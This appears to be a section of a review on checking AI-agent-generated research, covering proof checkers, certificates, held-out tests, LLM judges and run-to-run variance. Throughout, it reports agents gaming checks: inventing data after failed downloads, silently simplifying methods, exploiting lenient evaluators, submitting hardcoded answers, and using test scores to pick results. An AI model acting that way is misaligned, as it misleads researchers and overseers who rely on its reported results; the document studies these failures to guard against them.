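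*BeyondSWE* (2026) turns the commands that worked into a Dockerfile, builds the image, runs the tests five times and discards tasks whose results vary. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) saves the set-up steps with checks and notes on repairs, so that later agents can replay them from a clean start.

### The audit-grade harness

*Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines several of these safeguards for simulations and other scientific computing. A human supervises the agent, which calls scientific programs from a registry. Each program runs in its own container with a pinned version, so the agent does not have to install it. A managed cloud service supplies enough computing power to run simulations at the level of detail the study requires. The other two components are the action log and the separate verifier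 described earlier.

The design targets three failures that its developers had seen in several sciences. An agent may read a program's documentation and then ignore it when writing code. It may invent plausible data when an outside source returns an error. It may also replace a method with a simpler one without disclosing the change. Managed computing removes one common reason for the third failure, since an agent with enough computing power has less need to simplify a simulation.

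The developers tried the harness on three case studies based on published research. One concerned a metasurface, a very thin optical component, and another mapped the effects of changes in the cancer-related gene BRCA1 onto the structure of its protein. The third repeated a study of heat and airflow in a data centre, using the published solver settings and the same mesh resolution (how finely the simulation divides up the space). A coarser mesh would have needed less computation but could have given different temperatures.

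These case studies show that the components can work together on demanding problems. They provide no comparative success rates, so we don't know how much the whole harness, or any one component, reduces errors. Pinned programs and a complete log can't stop an agent from inventing data after a failed download. The log will contain the error message, but someone has to compare the log with the finished paper.

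## How results are scored: proof checkers, fixed evaluators and held-out data

Once an agent's code has run, a check must determine whether the result is correct or good enough. Ding and colleagues rank these checks in eight tiers, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's opinion at the bottom. The table below lists five kinds of check, starting with those that establish the most.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
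|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | A statement and a proof in a formal language | The statement follows from the definitions and axioms | The statement may not mean what the paper claims |
| Certificate | An object, such as a circuit, and a program that checks it | This object has the stated property | The program may have a bug, or the object may not be new |
| Deterministic evaluator | A program or design | It earns this score under fixed test conditions | The conditions may be unrealistic, or the solution may exploit the evaluator |
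| Metric on held-out data | Predictions for data that the agent has not seen | The method performs about this well on similar data | Test data may have leaked, or the score may be lucky |
| LLM judge | A paper, sometimes with its code and logs | A model found no serious problem | The judge may miss errors or object to sound work |

Most machine-learning experiments have to rely on the last three.

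### A proof that anyone can recheck

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, so better algorithms could reduce the exponent, but it would always grow in proportion to n.

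The theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as 2 raised to a constant multiple of n × log log n / √(log n), apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. Dividing that exponent by n leaves a constant multiple of log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The exponent therefore eventually falls below cn for any constant c > 0, so the hypothesis is false.

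OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel takes a formal statement and its proof, and accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions and axioms. Anyone can repeat this check without access to OpenAI's model, and the outcome doesn't depend on how the model found the proof.

The search itself may not be repeatable. Earlier that month OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on open problems, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the company's AI solved under 10% of the problems it received. Most of its searches therefore failed, though this doesn't show how often the AI would solve the same problem twice. With a proof checker, failed searches cost money but don't make the successful ones less reliable. The refutation also doesn't depend on one search, because Anthropic published its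 own version and two researchers then wrote simpler proofs.

A checked proof can still be hard to understand. OpenAI used AI to refute a hypothesis proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, and Impagliazzo called the first version of the proof completely unreadable, according to a *China Science Daily* report (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*). He joined a group that prepared a clearer version before the release and plans to write a fully readable proof. OpenAI describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

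### Whether the formal statement matches the claim

According to Lean's documentation, an accepted proof is meaningful only if the formal statement means what was intended and the imported libraries are trustworthy. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the formal statement about the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) with the intended result and found that the statement was correct. The Lean proof gives a slightly weaker running-time bound than the written proof, but this bound also refutes the hypothesis.

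Szeider also calculated that the version of the algorithm with the best bound saves no time unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Below that size, it tries every possibility. The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, so it doesn't show that anyone can now solve practical problems faster.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a misstatement that is easy to miss. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. A direct translation into Lean might use Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and would then be false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean can then accept a proof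 of the wrong statement.

Some formal challenges leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the tool Comparator checks whether a proof uses only permitted axioms and whether the kernel accepts it. Suppose a challenge asks the solver to define a statement and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the solver can define the statement as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence trivial to prove. This proof passes both checks but doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true, so someone still has to inspect the definition.

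Checking a statement can take a lot of work if the definitions it needs aren't in Lean's trusted mathematics library. A Xena post reports that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines of additional code. The company Axiom has a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all these definitions carefully, but considers the proof's existence strong evidence that they are right.

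The formal theorem may also differ from the paper's main result. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary in the paper.

Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows this for OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. If any Lean proof that passes is enough, an AI system can replace a faulty step in the written argument with a different one that works. The theorem is then proved, but readers who want to learn from the written argument have to check it separately.

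The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 a repository appeared containing a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the official kernel. The proof also passed an older version of an independent kernel because that version had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the official kernel an hour after receiving a minimal example of the bug.

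Lean now ships with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof with several at once. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking method is consistent, although compiler bugs could still affect it (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, describes how mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not seen an agent exploit a kernel bug unless someone had asked it to, so the more likely problem is that the formal statement doesn't match the claim it is meant to express.

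### Certificates and the programs that check them

A certificate is an object that anyone can check directly, usually with a short program. If an agent claims that it can sort any 31 numbers with a fixed sequence of 180 comparisons, the certificate is the sequence, known as a sorting network. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every list of numbers, so a program can check the claim by testing all 2³¹ lists of zeros and ones, which takes about 15 seconds. The check has no sampling error, but the reader has to trust an ordinary program instead of a proof kernel.

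*Infinity Machine* reports four results of this kind that improved on published records in quantum information. One is a circuit that prepares an error-protected quantum state with 44 gates in six steps, whereas the earlier 44-gate circuit took eight. Two methods, including a full simulation, confirmed the new circuit. For a result on noisy quantum channels, the operator ran the previous record holders' checking program unchanged. Passing that program is stronger evidence than passing a checker written by the agent that found the solution.

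The search for the circuit was much less dependable than the result. In the first session, all four runs returned the circuit they had started with. A run in the second session wrote a new search program and found the six-step circuit in under a minute.

The system can also choose a problem and write the checking program itself, which requires more safeguards:

1. The harness runs the checker on examples with known answers, including invalid solutions that it must reject.
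2. A second agent confirms that the problem is still open and tries to get invalid solutions past the checker.
3. After the search, another agent that has never seen the checker writes its own and tests the best solution.

In three runs without human help, costing $8 to $10 each, the system matched existing records but beat none. In one run, the first agent cited a record of 215 for a type of error-correcting code, but the second agent found public codes of up to 223. Without this second safeguard, the system could have rediscovered a known code and reported it as a new record, because a certificate shows that an object is valid but not that it is new, which requires a literature search.

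All three safeguards missed a mistake in the run on sorting networks, where fewer comparisons are better. The agent had entered the range of scores backwards, so 186 comparisons scored 1.0 and the record of 180 scored 0.455. A record-breaking network with 179 would have scored 0.364, and the system would not have reported it. The safeguards checked whether solutions were valid but not whether better ones scored higher. Comparing the scores of two known solutions would have revealed the error.

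### The standard test procedure

An empirical claim, such as "this training method is more accurate", rarely has a certificate. The standard procedure in machine learning is meant to stop the choice of method from influencing its final test:

1. Before the experiment, the researchers fix the metric and the baseline. Otherwise the agent could try several of each and report the most flattering pair.
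2. They divide the data into training, validation and test sets. The agent fits its models to the training set and uses the validation set to choose among them.
3. They limit what the agent can learn from the evaluator. Someone who can submit thousands of answers and see each score can work out much of the answer key.
4. The agent submits one final version, and a program outside its sandbox computes the test score.

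The best validation score usually overstates performance because an agent that tries many versions tends to pick one that did well on the validation set partly by chance. The test score avoids this bias only if nobody has used it to make a choice. If the agent revises its method after seeing the test score, the test set becomes a second validation set.

*Infinity Machine* uses a similar separation for tasks with hidden data. The agents see a public score, the harness selects the solution with the best public score, and the reported result is that solution's private score. In one task, the agents redesigned a matrix-multiplication circuit to use less energy. A deterministic evaluator simulated each design at a fixed clock speed and rejected any that computed incorrectly, missed its timing limits or took up too much space. The best design cut the energy per operation from 578.9 to 128.8 femtojoules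 in the public test and used 130.1 in the private one, about 1% more.

That small gap shows that the design was not tuned to one set of numbers, but the private test shared the public test's assumptions. The energy figures come from a model of a manufacturing process, not from a finished chip. The design also needs its weights to arrive in exactly eight clock cycles, as in the test program. Another device might load them differently, and a private test with the same loading pattern can't detect the resulting failure.

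*The More You Automate, the Less You See*, by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, provides more pairs of scores, from 12 runs of a system called Agent Laboratory in which the system's own paper gave both validation and test accuracy. Validation accuracy was higher in four runs and lower in eight. On average it was half a percentage point higher, but one run with a gap of 10.4 points accounts for all of that difference. These runs show no consistent gap, but they don't show that a large search is safe, because the system could see test results while choosing what to report.

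### Four pitfalls in an agent's own tests

Luo and colleagues studied four ways an agent can make its results look better than they are. They tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2 on an invented task to rule out answers memorised during training. Each example was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", determined whether to accept it.

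The first experiment tested how each system chose benchmarks. Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, which had random names and appeared in random order. It could see the best existing score for each dataset but not the dataset's difficulty. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs where it made a choice. AI Scientist-v2 favoured datasets with high existing scores, and 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five groups. When the researchers removed the existing scores, that share fell to 18.0%, close to the 20% expected by chance.

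To detect data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that has learned the true rule should score about 80% or 70%, respectively, and a much higher score suggests that the system had access to the test labels. Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2 each completed 20 runs. One Agent Laboratory run slightly exceeded the expected score, at 71%, and five AI Scientist-v2 runs exceeded it, three of them scoring 100%.

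The code showed that neither system had looked at the test labels. In these runs, the systems had used only part of the data or generated new data, and the papers did not always disclose this. A score above the limit was still a useful warning, even though the experiment was designed to find a different cause.

The third experiment tested whether the systems favoured flattering metrics. Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to examples with many shapes and the other to examples with many colours. They then added errors that lowered one measure more than the other. A system that favoured flattering metrics would have tended to report the measure that the errors lowered less. Agent Laboratory mostly chose by the order in which the instructions listed the measures. When the shape measure came first, the system reported only that measure in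 all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure looked worse. AI Scientist-v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, often substituting a metric of its own. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but arbitrary choices still make results hard to compare.

The last pitfall, post-hoc selection, is running many experiments and reporting the one with the best test result. The researchers gave each system's selection step five finished experiments. In the control condition, the experiment with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices in both conditions.

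| Experiment chosen (200 trials per condition) | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, control | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best training and validation scores | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst training and validation scores | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used the test scores, and AI Scientist-v2 relied on them heavily. This is the most serious of the four findings because it affects every result that the selection step handles. It is also the easiest to fix, because the harness's developers can stop it from passing test scores to the selection step. A better model would not remove the problem if it still received the scores.

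The study covers two systems from 2025 and one artificial task, so its percentages may not apply to current agents, but the experiments are easy to repeat on a new system. Flipping labels and reversing scores tests an agent's behaviour without having to guess its motives.

### What an LLM judge can detect

An LLM judge is the weakest of the five checks because its output is an opinion. Ding and colleagues cite the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, who found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated the agent's work. The reliability of an LLM judge depends heavily on what it can read.

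Luo and colleagues measured this by asking a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to look for the four pitfalls. For each pitfall they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model first read only the paper, then read the paper together with the logs and code.

| Pitfall | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
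| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

When given only the paper, the judge did no better than chance overall. A paper that reports one successful experiment looks the same whether the agent ran one or fifty. The logs list every experiment, and the code shows which data the program loaded. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code with any AI-generated paper.

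Even with the logs and code, the judge makes many mistakes. It found 78.3% of the pitfalls but also raised a false alarm on 30.0% of the projects without one. If 100 of 1,000 submitted papers had a particular pitfall, a judge with these rates would flag 78 of them along with 270 papers without it, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. Such a judge is useful for deciding what a person should examine, but not for rejecting papers automatically. These rates may also differ for natural errors, which may be easier or harder to find than the many leakage and metric errors the researchers inserted by hand. Later judges with better access to files do better, as the section on auditing papers describes.

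### High scores from breaking the task's rules

Following the standard procedure doesn't prevent specification violations. Fei and colleagues describe two examples from their 800 runs.

In one task, an agent had to learn from examples how to solve differential equations. The evaluator compared its predictions with the true solutions for held-out inputs. For one equation, the task notes gave the exact solution, sin(πx). The agent submitted a program that calculated sin(πx) and never opened the training data, and the program's error was almost zero. The agent had checked that the formula met the equation's boundary conditions, so the mathematics was sound, but the program had learned nothing from the examples. The agent took a similar shortcut on a second equation, using the stated equation and starting condition instead of the data.

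Keeping the test data hidden did not help, because the formula was correct for the hidden inputs too. A stricter error limit would have made matters worse, because the formula would still have passed while a program that had learned from the examples might have failed.

In the second task, from quantum error correction, the agent had to search for the arrangement of operations that led to the fewest errors. Its program contained a real search, but the search ran only if someone changed a setting from 0 to 1. The evaluator never changed it, so the program returned a stored answer. The agent disclosed this in a code comment, which said that the program wrote out the precomputed answer by default. That answer probably came from an earlier run of the search, so the score may have accurately measured its quality.

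Whether a stored answer is acceptable depends on the claim. If the task had asked only for a good arrangement, the stored one would have worked as a certificate, however the agent had found it. But the task was to carry out a search, and a program that looks up one answer doesn't show that the search works. The task description should therefore state whether the evaluator tests an answer or a method.

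Fei and colleagues argue that adding a score gives the agent a new target to exploit. In both examples, the metric correctly measured the output's quality, and raising the pass mark would not reveal how the program had produced the output.

Hidden tests can provide some of that information if they change the problem and not just the data. For the differential equations, the evaluator could use a new equation whose solution is not in the notes. For the quantum task, it could change the pattern of errors so that a different arrangement is best, then rerun the submitted program. A working search would adapt to such changes, whereas a stored answer would fail. The agent must not see these tests or receive repeated scores from them, or it could tailor its program to them too.

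Reading a program's code can expose a shortcut that also works on the hidden cases. A reviewer could see that the first program never opens its training file and that the second skips its search. The harness can automate part of this check by recording which files a program reads and which functions it runs. That record can miss a program that loads the training data and then ignores it, so someone may still need to read the code.

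LLM judges also find more failures when they can see the code. In Fei and colleagues' study, the judge that could open every file and run code found about 81% of the expert-labelled failures, while a judge that read only the transcript, in a single pass, found 63.5%. The first judge also followed a more detailed procedure, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

An evaluator needs testing as well. Agents in *Infinity Machine* exploited lenient evaluators four times, usually on their first attempt. In one project they searched data from the space telescope TESS for new planets, and the operator rewrote the evaluator four times, twice to close loopholes the agents had used. The operator then tested the final version on 109 known planets and planet candidates, of which it accepted 77, and on 80 invented signals, of which it accepted none. It would therefore miss some real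 planets, but an agent could not get a claim accepted by making one up at random.

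## Variation between repeated runs and the choice of the best one

Two runs of the same agent on the same task may score quite differently. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late, and asked them to improve it. They measured each final program's AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one, on a hidden set of one million flights. The original program scored 0.7148. Six combinations of agent and model each attempted the task 52 times under the same conditions. Within a typical combination, the scores had a standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) of 0.0107. The spread between the six averages was smaller, at 0.0095.

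The scores varied mainly because the agents had written different programs. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained the final models from some of the finished programs from scratch, the scores changed by only about 0.0002.

### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What differs between runs | Does a fixed seed remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The language model draws its next word at random | Only if the server accepts a seed and its arithmetic repeats exactly |
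| Serving the model | Rounding changes with the number of requests the server handles together | No |
| Training | The initial weights and the order of the data | Yes, if the program uses the seed for every random choice |
| Hardware | Processors add up the same numbers in a different order | No |
| Choice of method | The agent picks another measure, dataset or model | Not if the seed only controls training |

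One changed word in an agent's reasoning can lead it to a different method, so tiny differences in sampling or serving can cause large differences in results.

A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. With the "temperature" set to 0, it always takes the most probable token, but repeated runs can still produce different text. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent a Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

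Rounding can make a model respond differently to the same request. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the order of additions depends on the batch size. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same request can produce slightly different probabilities at different times. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model outputs, and all the later text depends on that token.

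Thinking Machines Lab wrote "batch-invariant" software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a speed test, the software took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

Others have since made the fix faster and more widely available. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, cut the slowdown from about 61.5% to about 34%. The *Batch Invariance* documentation for vLLM, a similar program, describes a beta batch-invariant mode that users can switch on with one setting. Splitting a model across a different number of GPUs also changes the order of additions, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a fix for this.

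The slowdown from guaranteeing identical answers still depends heavily on the model and the software. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that batch-invariant software reduced server throughput by up to 74%. They instead fill each batch to a constant size while the model generates text, so most of the ordinary fast software can stay in use. This raised throughput by 15% to 324% compared with the batch-invariant approach. Answers are guaranteed to be identical only when the hardware, software versions and division of the model across GPUs stay the same.

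In early 2026, *LLM-42* described deterministic serving as used mostly for debugging and verification. Researchers who use a model through a company's servers usually can't control how it is served, because the company may change the software or the routing of requests at any time.

Two training runs with the same seed can also produce slightly different models, even on the same machine. This can happen because, when a program calculates how to adjust a model's weights, several processors may add to the same total in whatever order they finish. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that gives each processor its own subtotal and then combines the subtotals in a fixed order. Its developers report that this made training repeatable with little loss of speed.

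Without any of this randomness, an agent would repeat its choices, including the poor ones, but slightly different instructions might still lead it to make different choices.

### Success at least once and success every time

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run and its runs are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k runs, often called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that it succeeds in all k runs, often called pass^k, is pᵏ. An agent that succeeds in 70% of its runs therefore has a pass@5 of 99.8% (1 − 0.3⁵) but a pass^5 of only 17% (0.7⁵).

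Real runs are less independent than this. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoExperiment, a benchmark that gives an agent a machine-learning paper and its code with some functions missing. The agent must write the missing functions, run the experiments and report results within 5% of the correct ones. With one function missing, GPT-4o succeeded on 35.3% of tasks in a single attempt and on 48.2% in at least one of five attempts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 31.8% and 42.2%.

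If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, GPT-4o would have solved about 89% of the tasks within five attempts. It solved barely half because it failed many tasks on every attempt. More attempts help with tasks that an agent sometimes solves, but do little for those it doesn't know how to solve.

The five-attempt figure also applies only if someone can recognise the correct attempt. AutoExperiment picks it with the answer key, which a researcher with a new question does not have. Kim and colleagues instead asked the models to choose among their own attempts, which closed only part of the gap. These models are now old, but researchers still need a reliable way to choose.

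Choosing the best attempt works well when a team only wants a good program and has fresh data to test it on. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose the best of three attempts by its score on one set of flights, then tested it on the hidden set. After they rejected attempts that broke the task's data rules, the median AUC of the chosen attempts was 0.0081 higher than that of a single attempt.

### The best of many worthless changes

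Choosing the best result is misleading when the same score is used both to pick a change and to show that it works. Suppose an agent tries changes that have no effect, and each measured score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The change with the best score will still seem to help, and the apparent gain grows with the number of attempts.

| Worthless changes tried | Average apparent gain of the best one |
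|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 0.77 points |
| 100 | 1.25 points |
| 1,000 | 1.62 points |

The figure for 100 changes is the noise, 0.5, multiplied by 2.51, the average maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. An agent can easily run 100 small experiments. A harness can also build this bias in. Luo and colleagues found that two systems used test scores to choose which experiment to report.

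Choosing the highest-scoring run also favours runs that break the rules. Ten of the 312 flight-delay runs (about 3%) broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the labelled evaluation data, and these ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

### How many runs a comparison needs

To compare two methods fairly, researchers need enough runs of each to distinguish a real gain from noise. A common approximation for the number of runs per method is

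n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (noise ÷ gain)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the noise and the true gain are both 0.5 points, n is 15.7, so each method needs about 16 runs. Detecting a gain of 0.25 points takes about 63 runs per method, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

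Few comparisons of agents come close to the number of runs the formula calls for, which is roughly 39 to 113 per agent for the differences in the flight-delay study. With only three runs each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Averaging over many tasks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run was counted, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

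Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. If the baseline and the new method use the same seeds, a lucky seed may raise both scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels some of that effect. The number of pairs needed is the earlier n multiplied by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the paired scores.

| Correlation between paired scores | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 |
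| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 24 |

(The smallest numbers are slightly optimistic, because the researchers also have to estimate the noise from those few pairs.)

Sharing a seed helps only if the seed affects both programs in the same way. A new method that draws one extra random number at the start may get different initial weights and a different data order, even with the same seed. The correlation between the two programs' results can then fall to about zero, in which case pairing has no benefit. Pairing whole agent runs by seed usually doesn't help either. In the flight-delay study, the seed was just a label that the code never used. Testing both agents on the same tasks or the same hidden data can still help, because it removes differences in difficulty.

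### Agents that measured the noise themselves

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) describes 153 runs in which 18 models tried to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. The starting method needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Each run had eight GPUs, and the longest lasted more than a week.

The instructions gave an estimate of the noise between seeds that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of relying on this estimate, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the rankings. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that repeating a training run with the same seed changed the result, a fact the instructions deliberately left out. This variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds. An agent that knew this could compare two methods using the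 same seed and detect smaller gains in the same computing time.

The models found similar ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes much of the difference in their results to how they ran their experiments. Weaker models abandoned a whole family of ideas after one seed. Stronger ones retested borderline results on three seeds and ran the full eight-seed test only when their estimate of the noise justified it. The ranking doesn't prove that measuring noise caused the better results, since a stronger model may both measure noise and get better results for other reasons.

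To claim a record, an agent had to run its method on eight fixed random seeds. The average loss (a measure of error) had to beat a threshold slightly stricter than the target, so a method that only just matched the target would pass by luck about once in 1,000 tries. Across 100 such claims, the chance of at least one lucky pass would still be about 10%. The seeds were also the same for every claim, so an agent that submitted many versions could end up selecting one that happened to do well on those seeds.

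The agents' own performance also varied, and two runs with the same model and harness were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. The best Claude Fable 5 run had by then reached 3,010 steps and the best Claude Opus 5 run 3,045, so Fable 5's 35-step lead could have been luck. The weakest models were still at about 3,240, a gap that is much harder to explain by luck. Fable 5 eventually reached 2,726 steps and Opus 5 reached 2,920, but Fable 5's run lasted three times as long.

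Prime Intellect usually launched at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one. This is a sensible way to look for a record on a limited budget, but the final figures come from each model's selected run, so they don't show what to expect from a single attempt.

### Many AI analysts, one dataset

The speedrun had an agreed measure of improvement, but many research questions don't, and for those the choice of method affects results far more than the seed does. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data for a large stock-market fund. Each agent independently tested six hypotheses, including whether trading volume had changed.

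Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both can be right, because a rising share price can increase the value of trades while the number of shares falls. This choice explained 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates, and agents that made the same choice produced nearly identical estimates. More runs would therefore have given a more precise measure of the disagreement, but would not have resolved it.

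AI agents that are told which quantity to estimate still have other choices to make. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) specified the quantity to estimate for three datasets and collected almost 5,000 runs from four models. One question was whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions that better match their political ideology. Even among the runs that passed an AI audit, some estimates were positive and others negative, depending on choices such as which survey years to combine and which other variables to adjust for.

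The agents' instructions also affected their conclusions. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and others to search hard for supporting results. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The audit rejected many of the most aggressive analyses, which narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

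Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect in that study. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a stronger effect. In four fields, agents given opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. The two studies used differently worded instructions and different questions, so the size of the effect probably depends on both.

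### What the remedies cost

Retesting the winner on new seeds removes the selection bias from its measured gain. In the example of 100 worthless changes, the winner's average gain on new seeds would be zero instead of 1.25 points. The retest takes about 32 runs, 16 each for the winner and the baseline, whereas running all 100 changes and the baseline 16 times each would take 1,616.

This is cheap but can miss real improvements. If one of the 100 changes truly adds 0.5 points, it will score highest in a single round of tests only about 8% of the time. It will be among the top ten nearly 40% of the time, so retesting the top ten is a better use of the budget if the runs are affordable. At list prices, a flight-delay run cost $0.08 with one agent and $1.86 with another, so dozens of repeats are practical. Prime Intellect's multi-day runs were too expensive to repeat that often.

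A method may work only on data similar to the data used to develop it, and rerunning it with new random seeds won't reveal this. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the finished programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement over the original program remained.

Reporting every attempt takes almost no computing time if the harness already keeps a log. Readers can then see how many chances the agent had to get lucky, notice a score copied from the wrong run, and apply a stricter test. The simplest correction for 100 attempts divides the 5% error rate by 100, which raises the number of runs needed in the earlier example from 16 to about 38 per method.

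Researchers can also fix the whole analysis beforehand, not just the metric and the baseline. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team that had studied referees' decisions in football, and the agents' estimates clustered around that team's estimate. But written plans often leave things out. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) traces variation between runs to four choices that a published study had not described, such as how to treat a value that marks income as missing. These choices made the agents' samples differ by up to about 1,000 respondents. The original researchers' code settled all four, so a plan written as code is safer than a description.

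A checklist of known choices has the same weakness. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 decisions recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs did not fit a fixed list, and that one unlisted decision changed a conclusion. Fixing the analysis in advance also has a scientific drawback, because the agent may discover that the planned method doesn't suit the data. It can still run a different analysis if it reports both and labels the second as a later addition.

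Showing the spread of outcomes across agents requires more runs, but this takes far less effort than it used to. Gao and Xiao's experiment with 150 agents cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human study it imitated took 164 research teams the equivalent of 27 years of work. An average or a majority vote alone does not show the spread, since votes of three to two and five to zero give the same verdict.

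### Variation as a test of robustness

Some variation is useful, although all these remedies treat it as a problem. A conclusion that holds across many reasonable analyses is more credible than one that depends on a single choice. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had a language model reanalyse 180 published studies five times each. For the studies that human analysts had also reanalysed, the range of AI estimates broadly followed the range of human estimates. The spread across agents may therefore help identify results that are sensitive to method.

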